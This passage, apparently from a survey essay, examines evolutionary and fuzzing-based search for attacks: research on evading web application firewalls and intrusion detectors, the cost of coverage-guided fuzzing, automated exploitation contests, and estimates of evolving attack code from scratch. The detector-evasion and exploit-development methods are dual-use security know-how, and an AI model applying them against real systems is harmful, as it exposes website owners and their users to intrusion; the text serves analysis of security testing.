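Geneva's users wanted to read a page that the website was set up to send them, whereas a web application firewall protects the website from its visitors. Most evolutionary tests of these firewalls have used SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field, such as one on a login form, to try to get the website to pass them to its database.

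These firewalls usually give pass/fail feedback, so Appelt, Nguyen and colleagues, in *A Machine Learning-Driven Evolutionary Approach for Testing Web Application Firewalls* (2018), used machine learning to estimate how close each blocked attack is to getting through. Their evolutionary search uses this estimate as its score. They report that the method was effective and efficient at producing SQL injections that pass the firewall. Appelt, Panichella and Briand, in *Automatically Repairing Web Application Firewalls Based on Successful SQL Injection Attacks*, use attacks that got through to improve the firewall's rules.

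A search doesn't need such an estimate if it has access to the detector's own score. *WAF-A-MoLE* (Demetrio and Costa, 2020) studies firewalls that use machine learning to rate each request between 0 (harmless) and 1 (certainly an attack). Its program starts with a well-known attack that every detector rates at 1. It repeatedly rewrites the attack, keeps the versions with lower ratings, and stops when one falls below the alarm threshold.

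Demetrio and Costa kept the search from drifting towards harmless requests by allowing only variations that change how the database command looks but not what it does. Every candidate should therefore remain an attack, so the fitness function doesn't have to test for that.

Their program got past all the machine-learning detectors they tried, using a rented machine with six processors. They also compared one guided run per detector with 100 runs that made the same kinds of changes at random. Random changes were enough to get past the weaker detectors, but only the guided search got past the four versions of SQLiGoT, a detector that represents each command as a network of connected words.

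Demetrio and Costa trained most of these detectors themselves, on examples they had generated, because they couldn't get the original training data. They acknowledge that results could differ with real data, and that they didn't test firewalls that combine machine learning with fixed rules. An outsider also wouldn't normally see a firewall's confidence rating.

### Firewalls that people actually use

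In *DaNuoYi*, Li, Yang and Visser (2022) came closer to the conditions an attacker would face. They tested six types of injection attack against three open-source web application firewalls, including the widely used ModSecurity. The search's only feedback was whether a request passed.

They began by generating 20,000 test inputs of each type from a *grammar*, a set of rules for assembling valid attacks, and recording which ones each firewall blocked. They trained neural networks on these records to predict the chance that a new input would pass, and used that prediction as the fitness function. The evolutionary search then ran with 100 candidates of each type for 50 generations. Another neural network could translate a promising attack of one type into a similar attack of another.

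Because the researchers switched off parts of the system in turn, it is possible to see what each part contributed. These are the results for SQL injection against ModSecurity, with a maximum of about 5,000 passing inputs per run:

| Method | Inputs that passed, in a median run |
|---|---|
| Grammar alone, no evolution | 405 |
| Full system with new grammar inputs in place of mutation | 492 |
| Full system with random selection | 808 |
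| Evolution without translation between attack types | 1,798 |
| Full system | 2,232 |

Selection nearly tripled the number of successes here, from 808 to 2,232. But against one of the other firewalls, random selection found more passing inputs than the full system for two of the six attack types. The paper's text nevertheless says the full system did better in every case.

Evolutionary search also wasn't necessary to get an attack past a firewall. In a separate test, 8.3 percent of the distinct SQL injections from the grammar passed ModSecurity, so an attacker would need about 12 tries on average. For another of the firewalls, the figure was 97 percent. At the lower rate, 20,000 distinct training inputs would include about 1,660 that pass, so an attacker who needed only one would have it before the evolutionary search started.

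The method also depends on these leaks. If a firewall blocked all 20,000 training inputs, the neural network would have no examples of success to learn from, and its predictions couldn't guide the search. Demetrio and Costa's measurements indicate how much ModSecurity's settings affect this. It caught 86 percent of a set of standard SQL injections at its laxer settings and 96 percent at its strictest, before any search was used to alter them. Even at the strictest settings, about one in 28 got through, so successful injections were not rare.

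Other researchers have tried different kinds of learning on the same problem. *RAT* (2023), for instance, describes a web application firewall tester that uses reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour according to rewards.

### Behind the filter

Li and colleagues put a dummy web application behind their firewalls only to receive the requests, and counted every input that got through as a possible weakness in the firewall. That is reasonable for a test of firewalls, but it doesn't show how many of the 2,232 inputs would have harmed a real website. Some may have been useless, especially after a neural network had translated them from another type of attack.

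An SQL injection works only if the site has a vulnerability, and none of these searches looked for one. A site that treats everything visitors type as plain text is not affected. If a site is vulnerable, the firewall may be the only thing protecting its database, and an attacker who wants the data may not need to take control of the machine.

The experiments also gave the search more freedom than a real attack would. Durmuşkaya and Bayraklı (2025), who built a machine-learning firewall that runs on live traffic, observe that many studies rely on offline or simulated tests. Li and colleagues tested real firewall products, but on their own server, where blocked attempts had no consequences. At the 8.3 percent rate, the training stage alone would send a live website more than 18,000 SQL injections that its firewall blocks, and an owner who checks the logs would almost certainly notice. An attacker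 could avoid this by testing on a private copy of ModSecurity, which is open source, but the copy would lack the target's own settings and rules.

### Intrusion detectors

The search by Kayacik's group against the detector Stide came closer to a complete attack. Stide watches the requests a program makes to its operating system and raises an alarm when their order is unusual. It monitors what an attack does once it is running, whereas a web application firewall inspects the attack on arrival. The search had to hide the attack from Stide while keeping its effect.

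An intruder wouldn't normally be able to see Stide's anomaly rate on a live machine. To repeat the result in practice, an attacker would need a copy of Stide trained on the same normal behaviour as the target's, and a machine that still had the Traceroute flaw.

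## How does evolutionary search find software flaws, and at what cost?

Evolutionary search finds flaws by evolving inputs that reach more and more of a program's code, until one of them makes the program fail. The first flaws often take little computing to find, but each new one tends to take far more than the last, unless the searcher changes the method or the program's developers add new code.

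### How a fuzzer selects its inputs

The simplest fuzzers send a program random data and wait for it to crash. *Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Continuous Fuzzing* (Shirai, Nourry and colleagues, 2025) dates the technique to 1990. The only feedback is whether the program crashed, so an input that nearly caused a crash looks the same as one the program rejected at once.

Coverage-guided fuzzing gets graded feedback by recording which parts of the program run. The tester first adds small markers throughout the program that report when it passes them. The search then works like this:

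1. Start with a collection of inputs, such as a few ordinary image files for a program that displays images.
2. Pick one, copy it and change the copy slightly at random.
3. Run the program on the changed copy.
4. If the copy reached code that no earlier input reached, add it to the collection. If it made the program crash, save it for a closer look. Otherwise, throw it away.
5. Go back to step 2.

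The collection is the population, and a candidate is fit if it reaches code that no earlier candidate has reached. Unlike in the Celsius example, it doesn't have to beat the others to survive, so the population becomes more varied as the search goes on.

If a program checks the first four bytes of a file one at a time, each correct byte lets the program run further into its code, and the fuzzer keeps the input that got there. The fuzzer can therefore find the bytes one by one instead of having to guess all four at once.

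Reaching new code is only a stand-in for finding flaws. Shirai and colleagues reported that code coverage had gone up in 52 percent of fuzzing sessions that found a bug and in 21 percent of those that didn't. Coverage had gone down in another 28 percent of the sessions that found a bug, probably because developers had just made large changes to the program.

### From genetic algorithms to OSS-Fuzz

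*Automated Vulnerability Analysis* (Sparks, Embleton, Cunningham and Zou, 2007) described a fuzzer that used a genetic algorithm to favour inputs that took unusual paths through the program being tested. On a Windows server program, the fuzzer reached more code than random inputs did and got deeper into the program's logic. Jared DeMott and colleagues presented another genetic-algorithm fuzzer the same year.

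The method spread after Michal Zalewski released American Fuzzy Lop (AFL) in 2013. AFL keeps any input that makes the program take a new branch (a choice between two paths in the code) or take a known branch noticeably more often. This rule is simple and quick to apply. Many programs can process over 1,000 inputs a second. At 1,000 a second, a million evaluations take about 17 minutes and cost about 1.4 cents at the hypothetical rate of five cents per machine-hour used earlier.

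Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free fuzzing service for open-source projects, in December 2016. Five months later, Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that the service was processing 10 trillion inputs a day, or about 116 million a second. It had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, 264 of them potential security vulnerabilities. By May 2025, according to Google's *OSS-Fuzz* project page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects. Shirai and colleagues count 1,288 projects that had taken part by January 2025.

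OSS-Fuzz runs on 100,000 virtual machines, according to Google's description of the software behind it. The bug totals in that description date from February 2023, so the number of machines may also be out of date. At five cents an hour each, renting that many machines would cost $120,000 a day, or about $44 million a year.

### Why each new flaw costs more

Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, asked what a searcher gains by adding machines. They ran AFL and LibFuzzer, another coverage-guided fuzzer, on almost 300 open-source programs, using more than four years of processor time. They simulated the extra machines by treating six hours on one machine as 45 minutes on eight.

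In one study, adding machines greatly reduced the time needed to find the same bugs again. On one set of programs, a single machine took 5 hours and 55 minutes to make 166 fuzzing runs crash. With 512 machines, this would take less than a minute. But in a fixed amount of time, each doubling of the number of machines uncovered only a roughly constant number of additional bugs, so finding linearly more new bugs took exponentially more machines.

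The explanation is that some flaws are much rarer than others. In *STADS* (2018), Böhme had compared fuzzing to ecology, where a biologist catches animals at random and counts the species. The common species turn up on the first day, but a rare one may take years. If pᵢ is the chance that a random input triggers flaw i, the average number of different flaws that n inputs find is:

**S(n) = Σ [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]**

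The sum runs over all the flaws in the program. Each term is the chance that at least one of the n inputs triggers that flaw.

Suppose one input in 100,000 triggers a program's most common flaw, one in a million triggers the next, and each further flaw is ten times rarer than the one before. A machine tests 100 million inputs a day and rents for five cents an hour.

| Machines | Flaws found in a day, on average | Cost | Cost of one more flaw |
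|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7 | $1.20 | – |
| 10 | 4.7 | $12 | $10.80 |
| 100 | 5.7 | $120 | $108 |
| 1,000 | 6.7 | $1,200 | $1,080 |

One machine is almost certain to find the three most common flaws, and has a 63 percent chance of finding the fourth and a 10 percent chance of finding the fifth. With ten times as many inputs, the search is almost certain to find the fourth and has a 63 percent chance of finding the fifth, so the average number of flaws found rises by one. A thousand machines would need 86 seconds to match what one machine does in a day.

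The result depends on this spread of probabilities. If one input in 100 million triggered each flaw, one machine would find 63 percent of the flaws in a day and ten machines would find nearly all. Böhme and Falk consider equal probabilities unrealistic, and their measurements fit a wide spread much better.

A search can make many discoveries even when the resources it needs grow exponentially. In one simulation, a program had 1,000 flaws or other features to discover, with rarities spread evenly over 32 doublings. Each doubling of the machines found about 31 more. If the program had only 10, the search would find one about every three doublings. The number of discoveries a given number of machines can make therefore depends on how many flaws the program has, which nobody knows in advance.

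The paper gives an example in which Google's 25,000 machines have stopped finding new bugs, and a hundred times as many, or 2.5 million, then find five more. Once Google fixes those, an attacker would need another hundredfold increase, to 250 million machines, to find at most five more. The paper gives an attacker with 5 million machines, twice as many as Google, no more than about a 15 percent chance of finding even one. That looks too low, because five bugs per hundredfold increase is about 0.75 per doubling, which would give the attacker a roughly even chance.

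A tester can estimate how much is left to find without knowing the probabilities. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) uses Good-Turing estimation, which counts the things a search has seen exactly once. If 100 million random inputs have reached 50 branches exactly once each, the chance that the next input reaches a new branch is about 50 in 100 million, or one in 2 million. The estimate is less reliable for coverage-guided fuzzing, because each input the fuzzer keeps changes the odds of what it will reach next. Shirai and colleagues cite later work showing that earlier estimates for this kind of fuzzing were much too low.

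### Has the cost law held up?

Böhme and Falk assumed that machines share every useful input instantly and without overhead. In practice, sharing takes work and matters a great deal. In their preliminary experiment, 32 coverage-guided fuzzers that didn't share inputs gained little more from the extra machines than 32 fuzzers that ignored coverage.

*UltraFuzz* (2020), by contrast, reports that well-coordinated machines sped up the search by a larger factor than the increase in their number, and suggests that this might threaten the law. The result does conflict with the claim that finding the same bugs twice as fast takes twice as many machines, but the number of machines needed would still grow exponentially with the number of new bugs found. If doubling the machines tripled the search's speed, each doubling would find about 58 percent more new bugs than the law predicts, but that number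 would stay the same from one doubling to the next.

Böhme and Falk's own data also varied. When they ran AFL on six programs, the results for three followed the law closely and the results for the other three were mostly worse. On Wireshark, a program for inspecting network traffic, 64 machines covered no more code in 45 minutes than eight did. But on libxml2, which reads structured text files, coverage suddenly started growing faster. A three-month run showed two phases, each with its own steady rate, so an early trend may not predict what more computing will find.

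The largest body of later evidence is the OSS-Fuzz record. Shirai and colleagues studied 1.12 million fuzzing sessions from 878 projects, most of which ran one session a day. The first session found a bug in 36 percent of the projects and the second in 20 percent. By the 26th session, the figure had dropped below 5 percent, and it then stayed around 2.19 percent, even after thousands of sessions.

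That levelling off looks inconsistent with the law. If each doubling of the number of sessions yielded the same number of new bugs, the rate per session would be inversely proportional to the number of sessions so far. It would fall from 20 percent in the second session to about 0.04 percent by the thousandth. The most likely reason is that Böhme and Falk tested fixed versions of programs, whereas the projects in OSS-Fuzz keep changing. Shirai and colleagues cite an earlier finding that recent code changes introduced 77 percent of the bugs that fuzzing found.

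*Raise or Check?* (2026) simulated different strategies for deciding how many sessions to run on OSS-Fuzz projects. The strategies used between about 92 and 680 sessions for each vulnerability they found. The one that used the most also had the highest success rate, 2.78 percent, because it often kept going for longer. Another strategy had a success rate of 2.32 percent at about 180 sessions per vulnerability, so the small improvement took almost four times as many sessions per vulnerability. This is the kind of diminishing return the law predicts.

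An attacker's best target is a program that nobody has fuzzed yet. The 36 percent figure may be too low for such programs, because the projects in OSS-Fuzz are often prominent and already well tested. Closed-source commercial firewalls don't qualify for OSS-Fuzz, although their makers can run the same software themselves. If a maker hasn't, an attacker with a copy of the product could look for the easiest flaws to find before the maker does.

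### What fuzzing misses

Fuzzing needs a detectable sign that something has gone wrong, such as a crash. A program that lets the wrong person log in may keep running normally, so fuzzing misses such logic errors unless someone specifies what the program should never do and adds a check for it. For example, Google had to extend OSS-Fuzz in December 2021 to catch Log4Shell, a flaw in a widely used logging library that let attackers run their own code without crashing the program.

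Exact checks are another obstacle. If a program compares four bytes all at once, an input with three correct bytes gets no further than one with none, so the fuzzer gets no sign of progress. The Fuzzing Book's *Search-Based Fuzzing* shows how to provide one by measuring how far an input is from passing the check. In its example, a program continues only if x equals 2 × (y + 1). The input x = 274, y = 153 misses by 34, and x = 275, y = 152 misses by 31, so the search keeps the second. This method solves simple conditions quickly, but with more complicated ones the search can get stuck at an input whose neighbours are all as bad or worse.

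Hybrid fuzzers handle exact checks by combining random variation with *symbolic execution*, which treats the input as a set of unknowns, as in algebra, and works out which values would satisfy the check. Symbolic execution doesn't scale well on its own, because the number of possible paths grows rapidly with each branch. A hybrid fuzzer therefore relies mainly on random variation and uses symbolic execution when the search stops making progress.

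Driller, which Stephens and colleagues described in 2016, combines fuzzing with symbolic execution. It found flaws in 77 of 126 test programs, compared with 68 for ordinary fuzzing and 16 for symbolic execution alone. So a hybrid can get past some checks that stop a fuzzer, but fuzzing alone found flaws in almost as many programs. Symbolic execution also can't solve a well-designed cryptographic check, because that is as infeasible as guessing the key.

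A fuzzer also can't test code it isn't connected to. Developers make this connection by writing a small program, called a fuzz target or harness, that passes each input to the part of the software they want to test. If the harness never calls some function, running the fuzzer on more machines won't help test that function. Shirai and colleagues cite a study in which harness design caused 62 percent of the obstacles that stopped fuzzers from reaching new code.

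Google's *Leveling Up Fuzzing* (2024) reports that new harnesses found 26 new vulnerabilities in OSS-Fuzz projects that had already been fuzzed for hundreds of thousands of hours. Google used a language model to write the harnesses, which also added over 370,000 lines of code coverage. One of the vulnerabilities had probably been present for two decades in OpenSSL, a library that much of the internet uses for encryption. Google thinks the existing harnesses could not have found it.

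Another flaw turned up in a function that an existing harness already tested. Running every line of a function once doesn't test every combination of settings and data, so full coverage doesn't prove that the code is safe. In January 2026, OpenSSL announced twelve more zero-days. Schneier (2026), in *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL*, quotes the security company AISLE as saying that its AI system discovered all of them.

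These cases limit what the cost law means for an attacker, because it describes the cost of running the *same* fuzzer for longer. A better method can make a rarely found flaw easy to find. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (2022) modelled four ways of searching for vulnerabilities over ten years. The simplest kind of random fuzzing stopped finding new ones after a few months, but the other three were still finding them at the end.

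### From a crash to a working exploit

Crashes far outnumber the exploits they lead to. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* cites tests in which 4,000 crashes came from only 363 different bugs, because many inputs triggered the same one. In the early OSS-Fuzz figures, about a quarter of the bugs had potential security consequences. At that rate, the 363 bugs would include about 95 potential vulnerabilities, and an attacker might be able to use only some of these.

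Many of the remaining flaws only stop the program. An attacker can use them to take a service offline, but not to gain control of the machine. To gain control, the attacker has to use a flaw to make the program do something they chose, usually by making it write particular data in a particular place. Modern operating systems make this harder by putting parts of a program at unpredictable addresses and refusing to run data as code. An attacker may therefore need a second flaw to find out where those parts are.

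Evolutionary search helps less with turning a crash into control for the attacker because there is less graded feedback. Coverage shows that an input has reached new code, but not whether a crash is closer to giving the attacker control. A searcher can add measures of partial control, but this takes knowledge of the program and the machine it runs on. Human experts have usually done this part.

The distance varies from flaw to flaw. Heartbleed, a 2014 flaw in OpenSSL, affected about 2 million web servers. It let anyone read pieces of a server's memory, which could include passwords and keys, without controlling the server.

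### The Cyber Grand Challenge and after

The Cyber Grand Challenge tested whether machines could both find software flaws and exploit them. DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the final in Las Vegas in August 2016. Seven computer systems received programs they had never seen. Without human help, each had to find flaws, prove that opponents' copies were vulnerable and repair its own. As proof, a system had to show that it could control part of the program's execution or read secret data from its memory; a crash alone didn't count.

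Mayhem, built by ForAllSecure, won the $2 million first prize. Both Mayhem and the third-place system, Mechanical Phish, combined fuzzing with symbolic execution. Mechanical Phish came from the team that had developed Driller. The results were strong evidence that software could find and exploit flaws automatically, at least in a simplified setting. The target programs had been written for the contest and ran on a special operating system with only seven system calls (the requests a program can make to the operating system), compared with several hundred in Linux. Mayhem then competed against the best human teams and finished last.

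DARPA's next contest, the AI Cyber Challenge, moved to real open-source software and let teams use language models. DARPA reported that the systems in the August 2025 final found 54 of the vulnerabilities the organisers had planted and repaired 43. They also found 18 that nobody had planted. The software was much more realistic than in 2016, but the task was easier in that a system could prove a flaw with an input that triggered it, without turning it into an exploit.

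Combined methods have continued to find flaws in software that OSS-Fuzz already tests. FuzzingBrain's *What Changed Since the Last Campaign* lists 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects from its spring 2026 work, most of them found by checking OSS-Fuzz harnesses. Repairing one broken harness exposed a 25-year-old OpenSSL flaw.

Fuzzing still has an advantage over programs that only read code, because every crash comes with an input that reproduces it. Kilian and Ingram (2026), in *From Finding to Fixing*, say that OSS-Fuzz has almost no false alarms, whereas AI scanners often report flaws that don't exist and cost too much for most projects to run continuously. Both work for Google, which runs OSS-Fuzz, but anyone can check the reproducing input. Since July 2026, Google has used an AI system to write repairs for some of the memory flaws that OSS-Fuzz finds. During the trial period, Google's engineers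 review each repair before sending it to the project.

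## Could an attack program evolve from random code?

The searches described so far all started with something people had supplied: a working exploit, a grammar of valid attacks, a few well-chosen packet actions or a folder of ordinary files. A search that starts from random code has none of these. Very short programs that copy themselves turn up among random code, and a fuzzer has built valid image files starting from a single word. A substantial attack program would be far harder to evolve, probably because it is difficult to find a score that rewards the early steps, before any candidate does anything useful.

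### Tierra and Avida

In digital evolution, small programs copy themselves inside a simulated computer, sometimes with errors. *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms* describes the programs in systems such as Tierra and Avida as competing for memory or on logic and arithmetic tasks.

The ecologist Thomas Ray started Tierra in about 1990 with an 80-instruction program that he had written himself and that only copied itself. Its descendants included shorter copiers and parasites of about 45 instructions, which had lost their copying code and used a neighbour's instead.

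These parasites are probably the closest that digital evolution has come to inventing an attack. But all the programs in Tierra shared one memory, as in the programming game Core War, and any program could run another's instructions, so the parasites had no defence to get past. An ordinary operating system, by contrast, keeps programs out of each other's memory.

In Avida, a later system, programs can also earn extra processor time by performing logic functions on numbers they receive. In a 2003 experiment, Richard Lenski, Charles Ofria and colleagues rewarded nine such functions, with bigger rewards for harder ones. The hardest, which compares two numbers bit by bit and shows where they match, evolved in 23 of 50 populations. When the researchers rewarded only that function, it evolved in none of 50. The populations needed rewards for simpler functions first, even though a programmer could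 write the hardest one in a few lines.

These experiments didn't start from random code either. Lenski's team started with a program that could already copy itself. Bryson and Ofria (2013) also started with a self-copying program when they compared different versions of Avida's language in *Understanding Evolutionary Potential in Virtual CPU Instruction Set Architectures*.

The rarer self-copying programs are, the harder it is to do without that first copier. In 2017, Christoph Adami and his colleagues reported testing every possible Avida program of eight instructions. Of about 209 billion programs, 914 could copy themselves. Finding one by trying the programs in random order would take about 228 million tries, by the earlier formula for guessing without repeats. At 1,000 tries a second, this takes less than three days and costs about $3 at the invented rate of five cents per machine-hour.

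The copiers can be this short because Avida's designers built much of the copying process into its instruction set. Three of the instructions exist only for copying: one reserves memory for the offspring, one copies a single instruction and moves on to the next, and one splits off the finished copy. No ordinary processor has an instruction that finds another computer, gets past its defences and starts a copy there.

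### A language that tolerates mistakes

Avida's designers also made the language hard to break. On an ordinary processor, many instructions contain exact details, such as the memory address to jump to, and a random change to an address usually sends the program somewhere meaningless. All 26 instructions in Avida's standard language work without such details. The "add" instruction, for example, adds the numbers in two default registers (small storage slots). A marker placed after it can select a different register. If a mutation deletes the marker, the program adds different numbers but keeps running.

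A jump finds its target by searching the program's code for a matching sequence of markers instead of going to a fixed address, so inserting an instruction doesn't make every jump land in the wrong place. If there is no match, the program continues with the next instruction. The program's memory is circular, so execution can't run off the end.

Bryson and Ofria tested changes to this language in seven environments, with 200 populations of 3,600 programs for each combination. Each population averaged about 12,400 generations, or roughly 45 million programs. The two changes that helped in most environments were letting markers specify several registers at once and separating input from output. Some changes made things worse, and most had no consistent effect. The fine details of the language therefore seem to matter less than one might expect, though all the versions tested kept the basic tolerance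 for mistakes.

An attack program has to run on the target's processor, whose machine code wasn't designed to tolerate random changes. A searcher could evolve programs in a more forgiving language and translate the winner into ordinary machine code. That would solve the problem of broken programs, but the searcher would still have to work out what to reward.

Researchers also haven't shown that digital evolution will keep producing new things indefinitely. In *Towards origins of virtual artificial life*, Stepney (2025) takes full life to require self-maintenance, the ability to pursue goals, and open-ended adaptation, meaning adaptation that keeps producing something new. She concludes that researchers have made significant progress on individual mechanisms, but no virtual system yet meets all the requirements. The self-improving attacker in the 2018 essay would need something like open-ended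 adaptation, though it wouldn't have to be alive.

### Yampolskiy's argument

*Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) makes the best-known case against evolving programs from scratch. Yampolskiy reviewed the field's most celebrated results and concluded that nobody had evolved non-trivial software from scratch without human help. He counts software as non-trivial if an experienced programmer would need at least an hour to write it, and as evolved from scratch if the search doesn't start from an existing version of the program. The new program may still use existing libraries.

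He considers all the results that researchers had called competitive with human work to be optimisations, not new software. He quotes a 2009 review by Woodward and Bai, which found that evolved programs contained at most two nested loops (a loop is a set of instructions that a program repeats). He also thinks most improvements came from using more computation to search more possibilities, much as one would expect from random search. One of his examples is a run by the genetic programming pioneer John Koza, which produced two patentable inventions after 28.8 days on a 1,000-node machine. That was 9.3 times as long as the average run by Koza's group.

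The comparison with random search underrates evolutionary search. In a language of 26 instructions, making a program one instruction longer multiplies the number of possible programs by 26, so 9.3 times as many tries isn't enough to cover them. If Koza's group had been guessing at random, the extra time would have made almost no difference.

AI Programmer, a 2017 system by Becker and Gottschlich, must also have succeeded almost entirely through selection rather than chance. It is the example Yampolskiy criticises most sharply, and he suggests that "Brute Forcing Strings" would have been a more accurate title for their paper. The system took 5,700 generations to evolve a program that printed "hi" and 6,057,200, about 1,060 times as many, to evolve one that printed "I love all humans". The second text is 15 characters longer, so random typing with an alphabet of 26 letters and a space would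 need about 3 × 10^21 times as many tries to produce it. The comparison is rough, because the candidates were programs and many different programs print the same text, but the gap is too large for chance to explain.

Yampolskiy is right that the result is trivial, since a programmer could write either program in seconds. His main claim, that nobody had evolved a program worth an hour of a programmer's time, doesn't depend on the comparison with random search. He challenged other researchers to refute it with an experiment.

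He considers several explanations, including programming errors, unrealistic environments, too little computing power, and the possibility that software is unsuited to evolution. He concludes that the last two both apply. The space of working programs is very large and has gaps between its members, so a search that relies on small improvements gets stuck. He also estimates that simulating natural evolution would take far more computation than anyone has.

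He also doubts that a fitness function could score something like an operating system without asking human users, which would make every generation slow. This is less of a problem for attack software, because a computer can automatically check whether an attack has gained control of a test machine. But that check gives only pass/fail feedback, and nearly all random programs would fail it in the same way.

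Yampolskiy expected that artificial general intelligence, if built, could make it possible to evolve software by providing an "intelligent fitness function". His survey is from 2018, before language models could write useful programs.

### How brittle is ordinary software?

The gaps between working programs are smaller than Yampolskiy's argument suggests, at least around software that already works. Schulte, Fry and colleagues (2012), in *Software Mutational Robustness*, measured how often a random change leaves a program working. They used 22 programs with more than 150,000 lines of code in total, including a web server and an image converter, and defined robustness as

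**robustness = mutants that compile and pass every test / all mutants**

The average was 36.8 percent, and the lowest for any program was 21.2 percent. Changing the source code that people write gave similar results to changing the assembly code (machine instructions in readable form) that a compiler makes from it.

Weak tests could have inflated these numbers, because a broken program passes if nobody tests the broken part. To guard against this, Schulte and colleagues changed only code that the tests ran, and counted mutants that produced identical compiled code only once. Four small sorting programs, whose tests covered every instruction, still averaged 26.7 percent. They also inspected 35 surviving mutants of one sorting program by hand, and all 35 sorted correctly. Twelve of them differed only in the spaces they printed, and ten changed internal values in ways that didn't matter.

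These measurements directly support Agapow's view that programs are less brittle than people expected. They are also far above the fraction of one percent that Iliopoulos and colleagues gave for ordinary machine code, probably because the type of change was different. Schulte and colleagues copied, deleted or swapped whole statements or instructions, so every piece of the mutant was still legal code.

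A program this robust can change a great deal if it is tested along the way. If 36.8 percent of changes are harmless and the changes are independent, only about one program in 22,000 would survive ten changes made at once. A search that tests after every change and keeps the survivors needs about 27 tests to make the same ten changes. Schulte and colleagues used this method to accumulate 250 harmless changes in a sorting program of fewer than 200 instructions.

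Some of the harmless changes were also useful. The researchers planted bugs in 11 programs and generated 5,000 variants of each that still passed the original tests. In eight of the programs, at least one variant happened to fix the planted bug. They suggest that developers could use such variants to repair bugs nobody has found yet.

None of this helps much when the search starts from random code. A change is harmless if it preserves what a program does, and a random program usually does nothing worth preserving. The copy, delete and swap operations also can't create a statement that isn't already somewhere in the program. So the measurements weaken Yampolskiy's claim about gaps in the space of programs, but not his claim about starting from scratch. They also help explain why researchers who evolve attacks have started from a working exploit or from valid attack code.

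### How much computation did natural evolution use?

Natural evolution started from scratch and produced human brains. Several researchers have estimated how much computation it would take to repeat the process, to find out whether evolution could be a practical way to create artificial intelligence.

In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, Shulman and Bostrom (2012) counted only the evolution of nervous systems, which took less than a billion years. They assumed that each of the world's roughly 10^19 insects has as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, for a total of 10^24, and multiplied this by ten to allow for all other animals. Simulating one neuron takes from about one operation per second for a very simplified model to about 10^10 for a very detailed one.

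To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, a computer has to run a billion times faster than life. Shulman and Bostrom concluded that this would take between 10^31 and 10^44 operations per second for the whole year. Their own calculation gives about 10^34 at the lower end, so the printed 10^31 seems to be a thousand times too low. The fastest supercomputer at the time could perform 10^16 operations per second.

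Cotra (2020) used a similar method in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* to estimate the computation needed to train transformative AI (TAI), meaning AI that could greatly speed up economic growth. This "evolution anchor" is one of her six estimates, and Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors* defines it as all the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons. Cotra assumed that the typical ancestor was a tiny animal like a nematode worm, whose nervous system performs about 10^4 operations per second, and that about 10^21 such animals were alive at any time.

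| | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Length of time | 1 billion years (3 × 10^16 seconds) | 600 million years (about 10^16 seconds) |
| What they count | 10^25 neurons | 10^21 worm-like animals |
| Operations per second for each | 1 to 10^10 | 10^4 |
| Total operations | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 | 10^41 |

The first total uses the corrected lower end. Although the two calculations count different things, they come close to agreeing at that end.

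Counting genes instead of brains gives a much larger number. Yampolskiy quotes an estimate by Matt Mahoney that starts with 10^31 cells, each with 10^6 DNA base pairs, for a total of 10^37 base pairs. If cells copy themselves about every 10^6 seconds, they perform 10^48 copying operations in three billion years. Including the cells' other chemical work brings the total closer to 10^50.

The largest AI training run that Epoch AI had estimated by September 2025 used about 5 × 10^26 operations. Cotra's figure is about 2 × 10^14 times as large. Later runs may have been bigger, but even a run using a hundred times as many operations would fall short of Cotra's figure by a factor of about two trillion.

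These estimates could be far too high. Natural selection had no goal of producing intelligence, and much of it acted on other traits, such as immune defenses and parasites' ways around them. An engineer could also use smaller populations and cleaner tests. Shulman and Bostrom thought such differences could reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to narrow this range. Cotra gave the evolution anchor only a 10 percent chance of being roughly right, and gave an 80 percent chance that one of her lower estimates would be enough.

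The estimates could also be too low. They leave out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, and they assume that one run is enough. Any species that asks how it evolved will find that evolution succeeded on its own planet, even if it failed on nearly every other. Shulman and Bostrom point out that the human case therefore can't show how many runs it would take on average. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* lists some criticisms that would lower the estimate and others that would raise it, such as Jennifer Lin's objection that it omits the search for a suitable architecture.

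### Why an attack might need far less

The figure of 10^41 operations is for evolving general intelligence, not attack software. An attack program may only have to get past one filter or use one flaw.

Narrow skills can take far less computation to develop than evolution needed for their natural counterparts. Cotra's example is AlphaStar, a program that plays the video game StarCraft. Training it took about 10^23 operations, which by her figures is less than one second's worth of evolution's computation. If computation were all that mattered, she notes, AlphaStar should be no more capable than the earliest animals with neurons. But AlphaStar's developers didn't start from random code. They chose the network, the training method and the game.

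Shulman and Bostrom, Cotra, and Yampolskiy do not estimate what a narrow attack would take. Their totals can't be scaled down to the size of an attack program, because a program's size is a poor guide to the length of the search. Spafford's smallest typical virus was 200 bytes long. There are more than 10^481 possible files of that length, so even 10^41 tests would cover almost none of them. The search's success depends on whether a series of programs, each scoring better than the last, leads to one that works.

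Fuzzing shows that a path of small, detectable improvements sometimes exists without anyone planning it. In 2014, Michal Zalewski gave his fuzzer AFL a file containing only the word "hello" and had it test a program that opens JPEG images. After about six hours on an eight-core machine, AFL had built a file that the program accepted as a blank image, without being given an example image or a description of the format. The program checks a file in many small stages, so AFL could detect partial progress throughout.

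Many exploits are input files or messages, not complete programs, so someone who wants to exploit an image viewer may not need to evolve a program at all. But AFL's search ended at a valid image. To gain control of the computer, an attacker would have to continue past the point where coverage gives useful feedback.

The cost depends mostly on the longest stretch of the search without feedback. Suppose an attack needs 20 steps, each step takes a million random tries, and the search gets feedback after each completed step. At one second per try and five cents per machine-hour, the search costs about $280. If one step takes 10^15 tries instead, the cost rises to about $14 billion. An estimate for attack software would have to start by measuring the longest stretch without feedback for a particular target.

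## What changes when a language model proposes the variations?

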